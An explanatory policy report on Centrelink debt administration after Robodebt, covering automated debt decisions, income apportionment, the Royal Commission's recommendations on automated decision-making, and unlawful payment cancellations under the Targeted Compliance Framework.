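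In many other cases no officer is involved. The system can automatically turn a possible debt into an actual one, according to an Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audit of debt management. This can happen, for example, when a person reports a change in their circumstances and the new details show that they were overpaid.

When an officer does investigate, the evidence rules are much closer to the process before 2015 than to Robodebt. There must be evidence that the debt exists, and if the file does not contain enough, the officer should find out the person's actual income. Services Australia's *Acceptable evidence for verifying income when investigating debts* warns that averaging income over 12 months will give the wrong result for someone who worked for only part of the year, and may also be wrong for someone whose income varied greatly.

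The same instructions allow "other available evidence" when actual income is hard to obtain. This flexibility is sensible, because an employer may have closed and bank statements may be good enough. But in 2018 officials defended averaging as the best available evidence, and the instructions warn that averages can be wrong without prohibiting officers from relying on them alone. An officer who knows about the Federal Court's declaration will read the instructions correctly, but stating the limit in them would be safer.

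The officer then uses verified information to work out what the person received and should have received, and checks the computer's estimate against the result. Services Australia's *Calculating Centrelink entitlements and gathering information when investigating debts* also requires the officer to find out whether the person is legally entitled to any underpayments before offsetting them against the debt. DHS did not credit Deanna Amato for any underpayments.

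Services Australia's *General debt raising information* requires officers to record the decision, the legal provision behind it, their reasons, the evidence and the calculation. They must also explain why they did not waive the debt. If officers do this, the agency can tell a person why it believes they owe money, which it often could not do under the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI).

The audit found that staff whom Services Australia rated as proficient did not reach its target of 95 per cent correct decisions on new debts in 2021–22. The auditors also examined 71 cases that had ended without a debt. Officers had handled 58 of them by hand, and had not prepared the required document in 12 of those. Services Australia acknowledged that it should have raised a debt in two of the 71 cases.

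That year, internal reviewers decided 28,871 appeals involving debts and changed the decision in 33 per cent of them. The error rate for all debts was probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they think something is wrong. But the agency did not analyse the changed decisions to improve its training or procedures, so it missed an easy way to find repeated mistakes.

### How many debts the agency raises

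In 2024–25, Services Australia raised 1,400,365 debts worth $2.4 billion against people who had received social security payments, and recovered $1.6 billion, according to the ANAO's *Management and recovery of debt by Services Australia*. The audit of debt management gives the earlier figures. The averages below are the rounded value divided by the number of debts.

| Year | Debts raised | Value | Average debt | Recovered |
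|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 2,384,911 | $2.8 billion | $1,200 | $1.6 billion |
| 2017–18 | 2,493,474 | $3.2 billion | $1,300 | $1.7 billion |
| 2018–19 | 2,270,117 | $3.4 billion | $1,500 | $1.9 billion |
| 2019–20 | 1,758,484 | $2.4 billion | $1,400 | $1.8 billion |
| 2020–21 | 1,693,911 | $2.0 billion | $1,200 | $0.9 billion |
| 2021–22 | 1,636,710 | $2.1 billion | $1,300 | $1.3 billion |
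| 2024–25 | 1,400,365 | $2.4 billion | $1,700 | $1.6 billion |

The end of Robodebt explains only a small part of the fall, because the scheme produced a small share of the more than two million debts the agency was raising each year. Services Australia attributes the decline from 2019–20 to the pauses it applied during bushfires, floods and the COVID-19 pandemic. Payroll data may have prevented some debts since then, but these totals cannot show how many.

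"Debts raised" is also a misleading label, because it includes debts that the agency waives immediately. In 2021–22 the agency waived 565,092 debts this way, about a third of the total, averaging $61 each. It asked people to repay the other 1,071,618, which averaged about $1,880.

In 2021–22, the yearly reconciliation of estimated and actual income produced 42 per cent of debts and 73 per cent of their value. Changes in people's circumstances produced more debts, but smaller ones. Data matching and related compliance work, the category closest to Robodebt, led to 25,369 debts worth $53.5 million, less than 3 per cent of the total value.

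The system made 82 per cent of decisions without staff in 2021–22, which also appears to be the latest year with a published figure. Services Australia told the auditors in August 2022 that the share was 75 per cent.

Not all these automatic decisions created a debt that someone had to repay. But even if the system made all the waivers, it must also have raised about 865,000 debts for recovery, or four in every five. Full automation is therefore still the normal way to raise a Centrelink debt. The main difference from OCI is the information the computer uses, which is often something the person has just reported or, for a payment that depends on yearly income, a yearly figure.

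Officers handled only 18 per cent of all cases but made 87 per cent of the decisions that a person owed nothing. On those figures, about 35 per cent of officers' cases ended without a debt, compared with about 1 per cent of automatic ones. Officers received the more doubtful cases, so they would not necessarily have cancelled a third of the automatic debts. It would be worth having them re-examine a random sample of automatic debts to find out how many they would cancel.

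The agency has good reason to keep looking for overpayments. It estimated from a survey of randomly chosen recipients that it overpaid $7.2 billion in 2021–22 on payments for which DSS was responsible, or 6 per cent of the total. That is more than three times the value of all the debts it raised that year, even though the survey left out debts from yearly reconciliations.

In 2025 the government decided to stop pursuing many small debts. From 20 March 2026 it lifted the limit for waiving them to $250, the first increase in more than 30 years, and the limit now rises each year with inflation. The waiver does not cover fraud or serious non-compliance. The government expected Services Australia to waive or never raise about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26. Times News Group's *Support payments rise as indexation takes effect* reported that the change would clear about half the backlog of possible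 debts.

The government argued that pursuing a small debt often costs more than it recovers, as quoted in The Nightly's *Government wipes 1.2 million Centrelink debts as waiver threshold raised*. This is easy to believe, since waived debts averaged $61 in 2021–22.

### Automation, AI and the human check

Services Australia had more than 600 automated processes in October 2024. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) classes about 95 per cent of the agency's automation as rules-based, meaning that programmers have written down what the software should do in each situation. Some of these programs handle a claim from beginning to end, some pass one step to an officer and then finish the job, and some copy information between systems as a clerk would.

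Services Australia treats AI separately, using it to direct phone calls, read scanned forms and answer general questions online. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, dated October 2025, says that the agency does not use AI to process claims and that where AI assists with a task, "final decisions or actions are made by a human". The page still had this wording when it was last changed, on 1 May 2026.

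This promise would not have stopped Robodebt, because OCI followed fixed rules and so counted as automation, not AI, under the agency's definitions. The promise also does not cover the rules-based software that raises most debts today. The strategy requires new automation of both kinds to be risk-assessed and approved, and the agency has committed to pausing any system that stops meeting its requirements. But in 2025 it was only "considering" a review of its older automated processes, which include most of those now in use.

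The strategy also promises "opt out options" by design, but people cannot opt out of having payroll data filled into their reports. They can change the figures, which gives them some protection, but if they repeatedly reduce them, a compliance officer may call.

Welfare lawyers have criticised the agency's automation more broadly. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, urged the government to fix "shoddy" systems after the national auditor reported $5 billion in incorrect age pension payments between 2022 and 2024, according to The Point. The total alone does not show that automation caused the errors, since a pension can also be wrong because someone did not report a change in their assets.

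### Machine-learning trials on fraud and debts

In early 2025 it emerged that Services Australia had been testing machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases instead of following written rules. Officials described the trials to a Senate committee, as iTnews reported in *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*.

Two of the trials concerned fraud. One looked for signs that a criminal had taken over someone's identity and was trying to redirect their payments. The other tried to predict which disaster relief claims were fraudulent, so that staff could check them before paying. In both, officials presented the main target as a thief using another person's name, rather than a recipient who had misreported their income.

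A third trial used a model to search the backlog of possible debts for cases that would probably end with no debt, so that an officer could close them quickly. The agency's chief executive, David Hazlehurst, said that a person would still make each decision. The easy cases could go to new staff, leaving complicated ones for experienced officers.

This is a fairly safe use of a prediction, because a correct result removes someone who owes nothing from the queue. It may also save more work than the officials' evidence suggested. Reports of the trial cited an estimate that 7 per cent of debt decisions end with no debt. But that figure includes all the automatic decisions, and among the cases officers decided in 2021–22, the share was about a third.

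People the model does not pick out still face a risk. An officer who knows that the software has already removed the likely mistakes may expect the remaining people to owe money and look less carefully. Tom Studans, a welfare advocate quoted in Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*, asked which characteristics the models used and how they analysed each case, but the officials did not explain this.

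The agency's history gives some grounds for concern. In 2014 it built a tool that searched ten years of customer data for demographic traits associated with overpayment, according to Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* (2025). The agency has since abandoned the tool, and a spokesperson said the current fraud model has a narrower purpose.

Hazlehurst told the senators that the agency was "a long, long way" from putting any of the trial models into use and had no current plans to let AI decide entitlements. In October 2025, Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* (2025) said that the agency's trials did not use any systems with live customer data. The agency does not appear to have announced since then whether the fraud and debt trials have ended or gone further. In February 2026, it told the Independent Advisory Board (2026),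 which advises the minister, that it was introducing AI tools for staff and consulting staff about the change.

### Income apportionment

While replacing Robodebt, Services Australia was also dealing with an older problem in how it had calculated debts. Before December 2020, officers working from payslips often needed to divide a person's pay between two Centrelink fortnights. If the payslip did not show what the person had earned each day, officers used a method called income apportionment, spreading the total evenly over the pay period and assigning a share to each fortnight.

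It resembles income averaging, but the two methods start from different evidence and cover different lengths of time:

| | Income averaging under Robodebt | Income apportionment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the income figure | Employer's total reported to the tax office | Payslips |
| Period over which income was spread | Usually months or a year | One pay period |
| Why officials used it | They had no fortnightly figures | Pay periods did not match Centrelink's fortnights |
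| Typical error | Moves income from months of work to months on benefit | Moves income between neighbouring fortnights |

Suppose a person earns $600 in the first week of a two-week pay period and nothing in the second, and their first fortnight on benefit starts with that second week. Apportionment moves $300 of their earnings into the benefit period. At the rates assumed in the earlier examples, this creates a false overpayment of $102.60. This kind of error is much smaller than Amato's, but it could recur whenever a person moves on or off benefit in the middle of a pay period.

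Apportionment could help people who were on benefit throughout. If the person in the example had been receiving benefit in both fortnights, splitting the $600 into two lots of $300 would have reduced their payments by $205.20, compared with $282.60 if the whole amount were counted when they earned it.

The old law required knowing when a person had earned the money, and splitting it evenly gave only a guess. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the practice had been unlawful. By then it had affected many years of debts. In documents released under freedom of information, Services Australia notes that its system has no marker for apportioned debts, so staff had to go through the records by hand to identify the affected debts.

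One internal sample shows how common the practice was. Of 430 possible debts involving employment income, 333, or 77 per cent, relied on apportionment. Services Australia had enough evidence on file to recalculate only 63 of these. It completed 16 recalculations:

- nine debts fell, by an average of $351.70
- seven debts rose, by an average of $7,159.25.

Two of the increases looked much larger than they were because the original estimate had covered only part of the debt period. Sixteen cases with unusually good records are too few to show what would happen to the rest, but they confirm that a correct calculation could raise or lower a debt.

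Older debts were even harder. In a second exercise, staff needed paper files for 337 cases, which took 12 weeks to arrive from the archives. In 20 cases there were no records.

At first, officials dealt with the problem mainly through appeals. According to instructions released by Services Australia, the government did not expect to review past debts on its own initiative. If someone appealed, staff were to recalculate the debt from the best available evidence, starting with daily income where they had it. DHS had responded in much the same way to tribunal rulings against averaging.

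### The 2025 law and the resolution scheme

In 2025 Parliament passed a law that validated the past use of apportionment, so a debt is no longer unlawful merely because officers calculated it this way. The government combined this with both the higher limit for waiving small debts and a new payment. According to National Legal Aid (2025), people with apportioned debts of more than $250 could apply for up to $600.

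There are good practical reasons for the law. Recalculating every debt would have required searching for payslips that could be decades old, often without success, and some people would have owed more. In the agency's sample, nine debts fell when recalculated, by an average of less than $600, so the payment may make up for the error in a typical case. Validation also let the agency resume work on cases it could not otherwise have settled.

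However, the law corrected the government's legal position without correcting individual debts. The largest reduction in the sample was $1,498.05, more than twice the maximum payment. The law retrospectively removed people's sound legal argument against their debts and let the department that had misread the law keep the money. This was the opposite of what the government did after Robodebt, when it refunded averaged debts without asking people to prove what they had earned.

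People must also apply for the payment. They can log in to their Centrelink account, select the debts they want considered and submit a request, or apply by phone, according to a July fact sheet from the Department of Social Services (2026). Those who left the benefit system years ago may not know the scheme exists. According to the fact sheet, Services Australia may also ask people to start repaying apportioned debts again. They can still appeal, as with any other Centrelink debt.

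National Legal Aid had argued for waiving the debts altogether. Its executive director, Katherine McKernan, nevertheless called the government's August 2025 package "an important first step" and asked for deeper reforms to the quality and openness of government decisions.

### Progress on the Royal Commission's recommendations

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) sets out the government's commitments to change Services Australia, some of which are much easier to check than others.

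The Royal Commission had asked for legal advice on data exchanges between Services Australia and the tax office. Outside lawyers confirmed that exchanges of both yearly tax data and payroll data complied with privacy, tax and social security law. In 2024–25 Services Australia also introduced a new debt management program in response to the Royal Commission, and it plans to review the program every year.

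Progress on data matching has been slower. The government promised that Services Australia and the tax office would review their joint programs and document them properly. Two years later, ANAO (2025) audited Services Australia, found shortcomings in its data matching and record-keeping, and judged its management of clients' privacy only partly effective. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the auditors found the agency had not fully carried out the recommendations on data matching. It had published only 13 of the 32 protocols that explain what data it matches and why.

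DHS broke its own data-matching protocol under Robodebt, and outsiders cannot check whether the agency is following its current protocol because they have never seen it.

Other commitments were vague from the start. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia stop letting flags for vulnerable people expire automatically, and that it talk to the person before removing one. The government accepted this, but its response describes existing guidance and does not promise to end automatic expiry. It accepted in principle that there should be more social workers, but gave no number. When asked to consider a reference group of people who use income support, it pointed to its plans for service design standards.

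Services Australia committed to testing a direct channel for legal advocates with Economic Justice Australia. It also agreed to consult frontline staff when designing new programs, as it did on AI tools in early 2026. Such consultation will be useful only if managers are willing to change their plans in response.

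## New rules for automated decisions in government

Australia has no general law setting standards for automated decisions by government agencies. The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one, along with a body to audit the systems. By December 2026 the government had consulted on the idea and promised a framework, and Parliament had passed narrower rules on tribunals, privacy and disability support.

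### What the Royal Commission asked for

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider legislating "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". The Commission wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a clear path to review. It also wanted agencies to explain on their websites, in plain language, that they used automation and how it worked, and to make their algorithms and business rules (the written instructions that programmers turn into code) available to independent experts.

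Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. That body would examine each system's technical side and how fair, unbiased and easy to use the system was.

Requiring a path to review would have changed Robodebt the least, because people could already appeal, though according to Carney only about one in 2,000 debts reached the tribunal. Requiring a plain explanation would have helped more, since the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) letters and portal did not clearly describe income averaging.

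Publishing the business rules might have helped most. Readers could have learned in mid-2016 that the software spread the total income an employer reported evenly over the employment dates, which was the central fact of the later court cases. Carney notes that even the lawyers who brought those cases did not know the finer details of the scheme.

An audit body could have checked a sample of debts for accuracy, which DHS had not done by 2017. The Commission did not list lawfulness among the things for this body to audit, although the main problem with averaging was that it was unlawful. An auditor looking for unfair results would probably still have found the problem.

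### From consultation to a promised framework

The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023, but this committed it to little because the Commission had asked it only to "consider" a law and an audit body. A Senate committee on AI endorsed both ideas a year later, the same month the Attorney-General's Department published its consultation paper. Officials spoke with 46 organisations and received more than 40 submissions.

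In the paper, the department asked what safeguards agencies should have in place before launching a system and what rights people should have after a decision. Carney criticises the paper for ignoring monitoring and enforcement, the subject of recommendation 17.2. He also objects to a question about balancing transparency against protecting sensitive information, because the Commission had recommended transparency without that qualification.

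Both sides have a point, depending on which rules an agency would publish. Publishing how it calculates a debt lets people check the result without harming any investigation, and most of Robodebt's false debts came from the calculation. However, some people may learn how to avoid a check if the agency publishes exactly how it chooses files to investigate.

Work then slowed. After the May 2025 election the government made productivity a priority, and the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. The government later dropped the idea of a separate AI law. Carney writes that the follow-up to the consultation was "reputedly bogged down in interdepartmental committees".

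On 20 July 2026 ministers promised a framework, led by the Attorney-General, for regulating how federal agencies automate decisions. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that it was one of several AI safety priorities, along with privacy and workplace safety. The framework could be a set of binding rules, as the headline of iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* suggests, or a policy without legal force. Carney found too little detail to be optimistic.

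The government has more specific plans for AI companies. It intends to legislate national AI standards in early 2027, and its first proposals cover large data centres and safety conditions for training the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026) reports a plan for a regulator that could penalise such companies. That regulator would not carry out the audits of the government's own systems described in recommendation 17.2. None of these plans would cover a scheme like OCI, which used simple arithmetic.

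### What has become law

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if they use software to make, or play a substantial part in making, decisions that could seriously affect a person. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) notes that, under the privacy regulator's guidance, this duty applies even if a person reviews the software's output. The Act covers federal agencies as well as companies, so Services Australia must comply.

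Under this rule, DHS would have had to disclose in its privacy policy in 2016 that software was making decisions about debts. But few people read privacy policies, and a general statement about automated debts would not have revealed the income averaging. DHS could still have sent letters that didn't mention automation.

In 2026 Parliament went further for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. New provisions allow the scheme to automate certain administrative actions, and are meant to ensure that when a computer program makes a decision, the person is told so in the notice. With a similar statement in their OCI debt notices, people would have known that no officer had considered their case, and would have had good reason to ask for an officer to do so.

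Parliament has also replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new tribunal publishes its reasons in important cases and can refer a systemic problem to the head of the department or to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body. Carney's 2017 ruling against averaging changed only one debt and was not published. A member who made the same ruling now could bring the problem directly to the department head. But the tribunal does not have to make these referrals, and it can act only after somebody appeals.

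In March 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman advised agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating decisions that involve discretion. A government policy on AI, updated in December 2025, requires agencies to name someone responsible for each use of AI and to take steps based on the risk of that use.

### The bill before Parliament

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to put both of the Commission's recommendations into law. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) quotes her complaint that the government had accepted the recommendations but not implemented them. Chaney was right that there was no general law or audit body. However, ministers had promised a framework seven weeks earlier, so Wright overstates the case in reporting that the government had made no commitment to safeguards.

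According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, the bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a person accountable, with stricter controls for high-risk systems (OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026)). It would also prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

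The ban on unlawful automation would have added little under Robodebt, because income averaging was already unlawful and officials insisted it was lawful. The duty to explain would have been more useful, since OCI's debt notices did not show how DHS had calculated the amount. The limit on automating judgements might have left the decision to charge the 10 per cent recovery fee with an officer.

Chaney's main current example is an automated tool that decides how much home support older people receive. She told Parliament that staff could not override a result they believed was wrong. She also accepted that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people. The Council on the Ageing, an advocacy group for older Australians, supports the bill and wants people to have access to someone with the authority to change a decision.

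The government does not need the bill in order to act, and private members' bills rarely pass without its support. In December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Step of Robodebt it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal can publish rulings and refer systemic problems | Law | DHS's response to rulings against averaging |
| Disclosure in privacy policies | Law, from 10 December 2026 | Information on DHS's website |
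| Notice that a computer made the decision | Law, for the NDIS only | The debt notice |
| Ombudsman's advice on automating discretion | Guidance | Possibly the automatic recovery fee |
| Policy on AI in government | Government policy | Probably none, because OCI did not use AI |
| Framework led by the Attorney-General | Proposal | Unclear until the government publishes details |
| Chaney's safeguards | Bill | Risk checks before launch and explanations afterwards |
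| Body to audit automated decisions | Recommended, and included in Chaney's aims | Checks on debts after launch |

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, a separate penalty system for jobseekers, shows how well agencies have applied the lessons of Robodebt. It began in 2018 and penalises people on income support who do not complete required tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it. Contractors called employment services providers set most people's tasks, and Services Australia decides the penalties.

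The penalties build up in stages:

1. A person who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit.
2. After three demerits, the provider checks whether the person is able to do what is required. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment.
3. If it finds that they are able, they enter the "Penalty Zone". Their first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'.
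4. A third failure can lead to cancellation. The person then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Software does much of this work. In the Penalty Zone, it automatically suspends a payment before an officer at Services Australia considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until July 2024, if the officer rejected the excuse for a third failure and recorded the result, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

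In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* criticised the automatic suspensions for making it harder to challenge penalties. The Ombudsman suggested giving people five days to get in touch or explain themselves before a suspension. Currently the suspension comes first, a sequence similar to Robodebt's, in which people often had to correct a debt after DHS had raised it.

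### How the cancellations became unlawful

The automatic cancellation matched the law until April 2022. Under that law, the department's Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, it might not be appropriate for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

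Nobody changed the software or the officers' procedures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that officers were not considering the new question and had no opportunity to do so in the software. The cancellations were therefore unlawful.

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice and had planned no changes. Its policy staff thought the department's lawyers understood how the software worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording required. This failing was less serious than Robodebt's, where officials concealed legal warnings, but people still lost money through unlawful decisions.

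An officer was involved in each of these cancellations, but this did not prevent the error because the officer decided only whether the excuse was reasonable and the software did the rest. A law requiring "human involvement" would have to specify which questions a person must decide. Publishing the business rules could also have helped, because an outside lawyer could have seen that the software still treated cancellation as compulsory.

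Parliament had added a safeguard to the same 2022 law, requiring the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR had a draft when the Royal Commission reported, but put it on hold to keep the framework consistent with the Attorney-General's Department's work on government-wide rules.

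The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and amended it later if necessary. By waiting for a general law on automated decisions, DEWR delayed a protection that Parliament had already required. It consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 but had not yet issued the framework.

### How many people were affected

Between April 2022 and July 2024 there were 985 unlawful cancellations under this power, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but only about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

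Carney notes that DEWR took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman until late 2024, several months after the pause. Meanwhile, another 45 people had lost payments automatically under a different power, which applies when someone with a suspended payment does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks.

Estimates for other parts of the framework are much larger. In March 2025, when DEWR paused more penalties, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said the newly revealed failures affected over 10,000 people. Economic Justice Australia later estimated that payments to about 310,000 people had been cancelled illegally.

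The Ombudsman mentioned the last estimate in connection with the four-week rule but did not adopt it as a finding. Welfare groups say that more than 80,000 payments a year were being cancelled under the rules that resumed in October 2026. At that rate, 310,000 would be almost four years of cancellations, so the estimate probably treats a whole category of decisions as unlawful instead of counting individual mistakes. A court would have to decide whether the whole category is unlawful.

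Deloitte reviewed the framework's software and found problems beyond the 2022 amendment. In June 2025 it concluded that it could not give assurance about the integrity of the decisions. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the software had become unstable and did not match the policy or the law. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the work as advisory, not a formal audit, but DEWR's own records also show problems. In 2020 its IT staff found an error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

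By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. Four weeks of JobSeeker, the main unemployment payment, at its lowest rate was $1,430 in August 2025. The money therefore seems to have replaced lost benefits but done little to compensate people for consequences such as missed rent.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called DEWR's approach to compensation unfair because people seeking more money had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused. Since October 2026, DEWR has used its own data to invite people who are likely to qualify, but they still have to make a claim.

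### Why some penalties resumed in October 2026

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two of the paused penalties. It can again cancel a payment when someone does not reconnect within four weeks, and suspend a payment when someone refuses suitable work. The head of the department had said in August that this would depend on successful testing (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). DEWR also had to change the software and give decision-makers better guidance.

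Duggan's main reason was that DEWR must administer the law as Parliament passed it. He kept other penalties paused, including the power used against the 964 people. He expected these penalties to resume in early 2027, once DEWR had arranged for people to take part in key decisions and use discretion where the law requires it.

Five organisations on DEWR's reference group for the framework objected. In the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they said the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. They also said that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties, and that automatic suspensions had continued throughout the reviews. They want the government to abolish the framework and compensate everyone affected.

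Duggan is right that a department head cannot set aside an Act indefinitely just because its penalties are harsh. Parliament should decide whether to abolish them. But his reason for resuming the penalties also applies to the Digital Protections Framework, which Parliament required in 2022. DEWR chose to resume cancellations before meeting that obligation.

The dispute over testing would be easier to settle. The Antipoverty Centre complained that the minister would not say what evidence she had that the system was lawful. DEWR could let independent experts examine the test results and business rules, as recommendation 17.1 proposed. Outsiders could then judge whether DEWR had met its own conditions, though this would not satisfy people who oppose the penalties in principle.

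### Carney's case for a regulator

In September 2026 the public sector union called for a pause on automated decisions. Pausing new systems would give the government time to write rules. It would be much harder to stop the systems already in use, because Services Australia relies on software for most of its debt decisions, and delays could leave people waiting for money they need.

Carney argues for permanent oversight. He thinks the reforms since 2023 protect individuals better but do too little to stop a harmful system before it affects many people.

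He also doubts that the usual preventive safeguards can work in mass government decision-making. Ministers keep large savings measures secret until they announce them in the budget, so the public cannot comment beforehand. By then the government is counting on the savings, and officials have a strong reason to defend the plan. Robodebt followed this pattern in 2015.

Carney is sceptical of co-design, in which people who will use a system help to create it. He argues that agencies mostly use it to gain approval for decisions they have already made. Public hearings before an independent body would probably offer enough protection, but he thinks governments would reject them because of the cost and delay. As a more practical option, he suggests introducing automated schemes as trials that agencies can change, with the Department of Finance accepting that the savings may shrink.

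Robodebt shows why a trial alone would not be enough. The Department of Human Services launched the Online Compliance Intervention even though most people in the 2015 pilots had not responded. A trial protects people only if someone outside the agency sees the results and can stop the next stage. Carney therefore wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm itself instead of waiting for complaints.

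He is less convincing when he rejects rules that vary with a system's risk. His example is income apportionment, in which each mistake was usually small but there were at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. An official judging one fortnight's calculation might well have called the risk low, but an assessor who added up the likely errors across everyone affected could have called it high. The example is a better reason to assess the whole system, as Chaney's bill might require, than to give up risk assessment.

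Carney also draws on the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who traces Robodebt partly to how the government makes its budget. Because DHS did not control welfare policy, it could offer savings only through more efficient service or tougher compliance, and an automated debt scheme seemed to offer both. A regulator might have stopped the scheme, but DHS would still have been under pressure to propose something like it.
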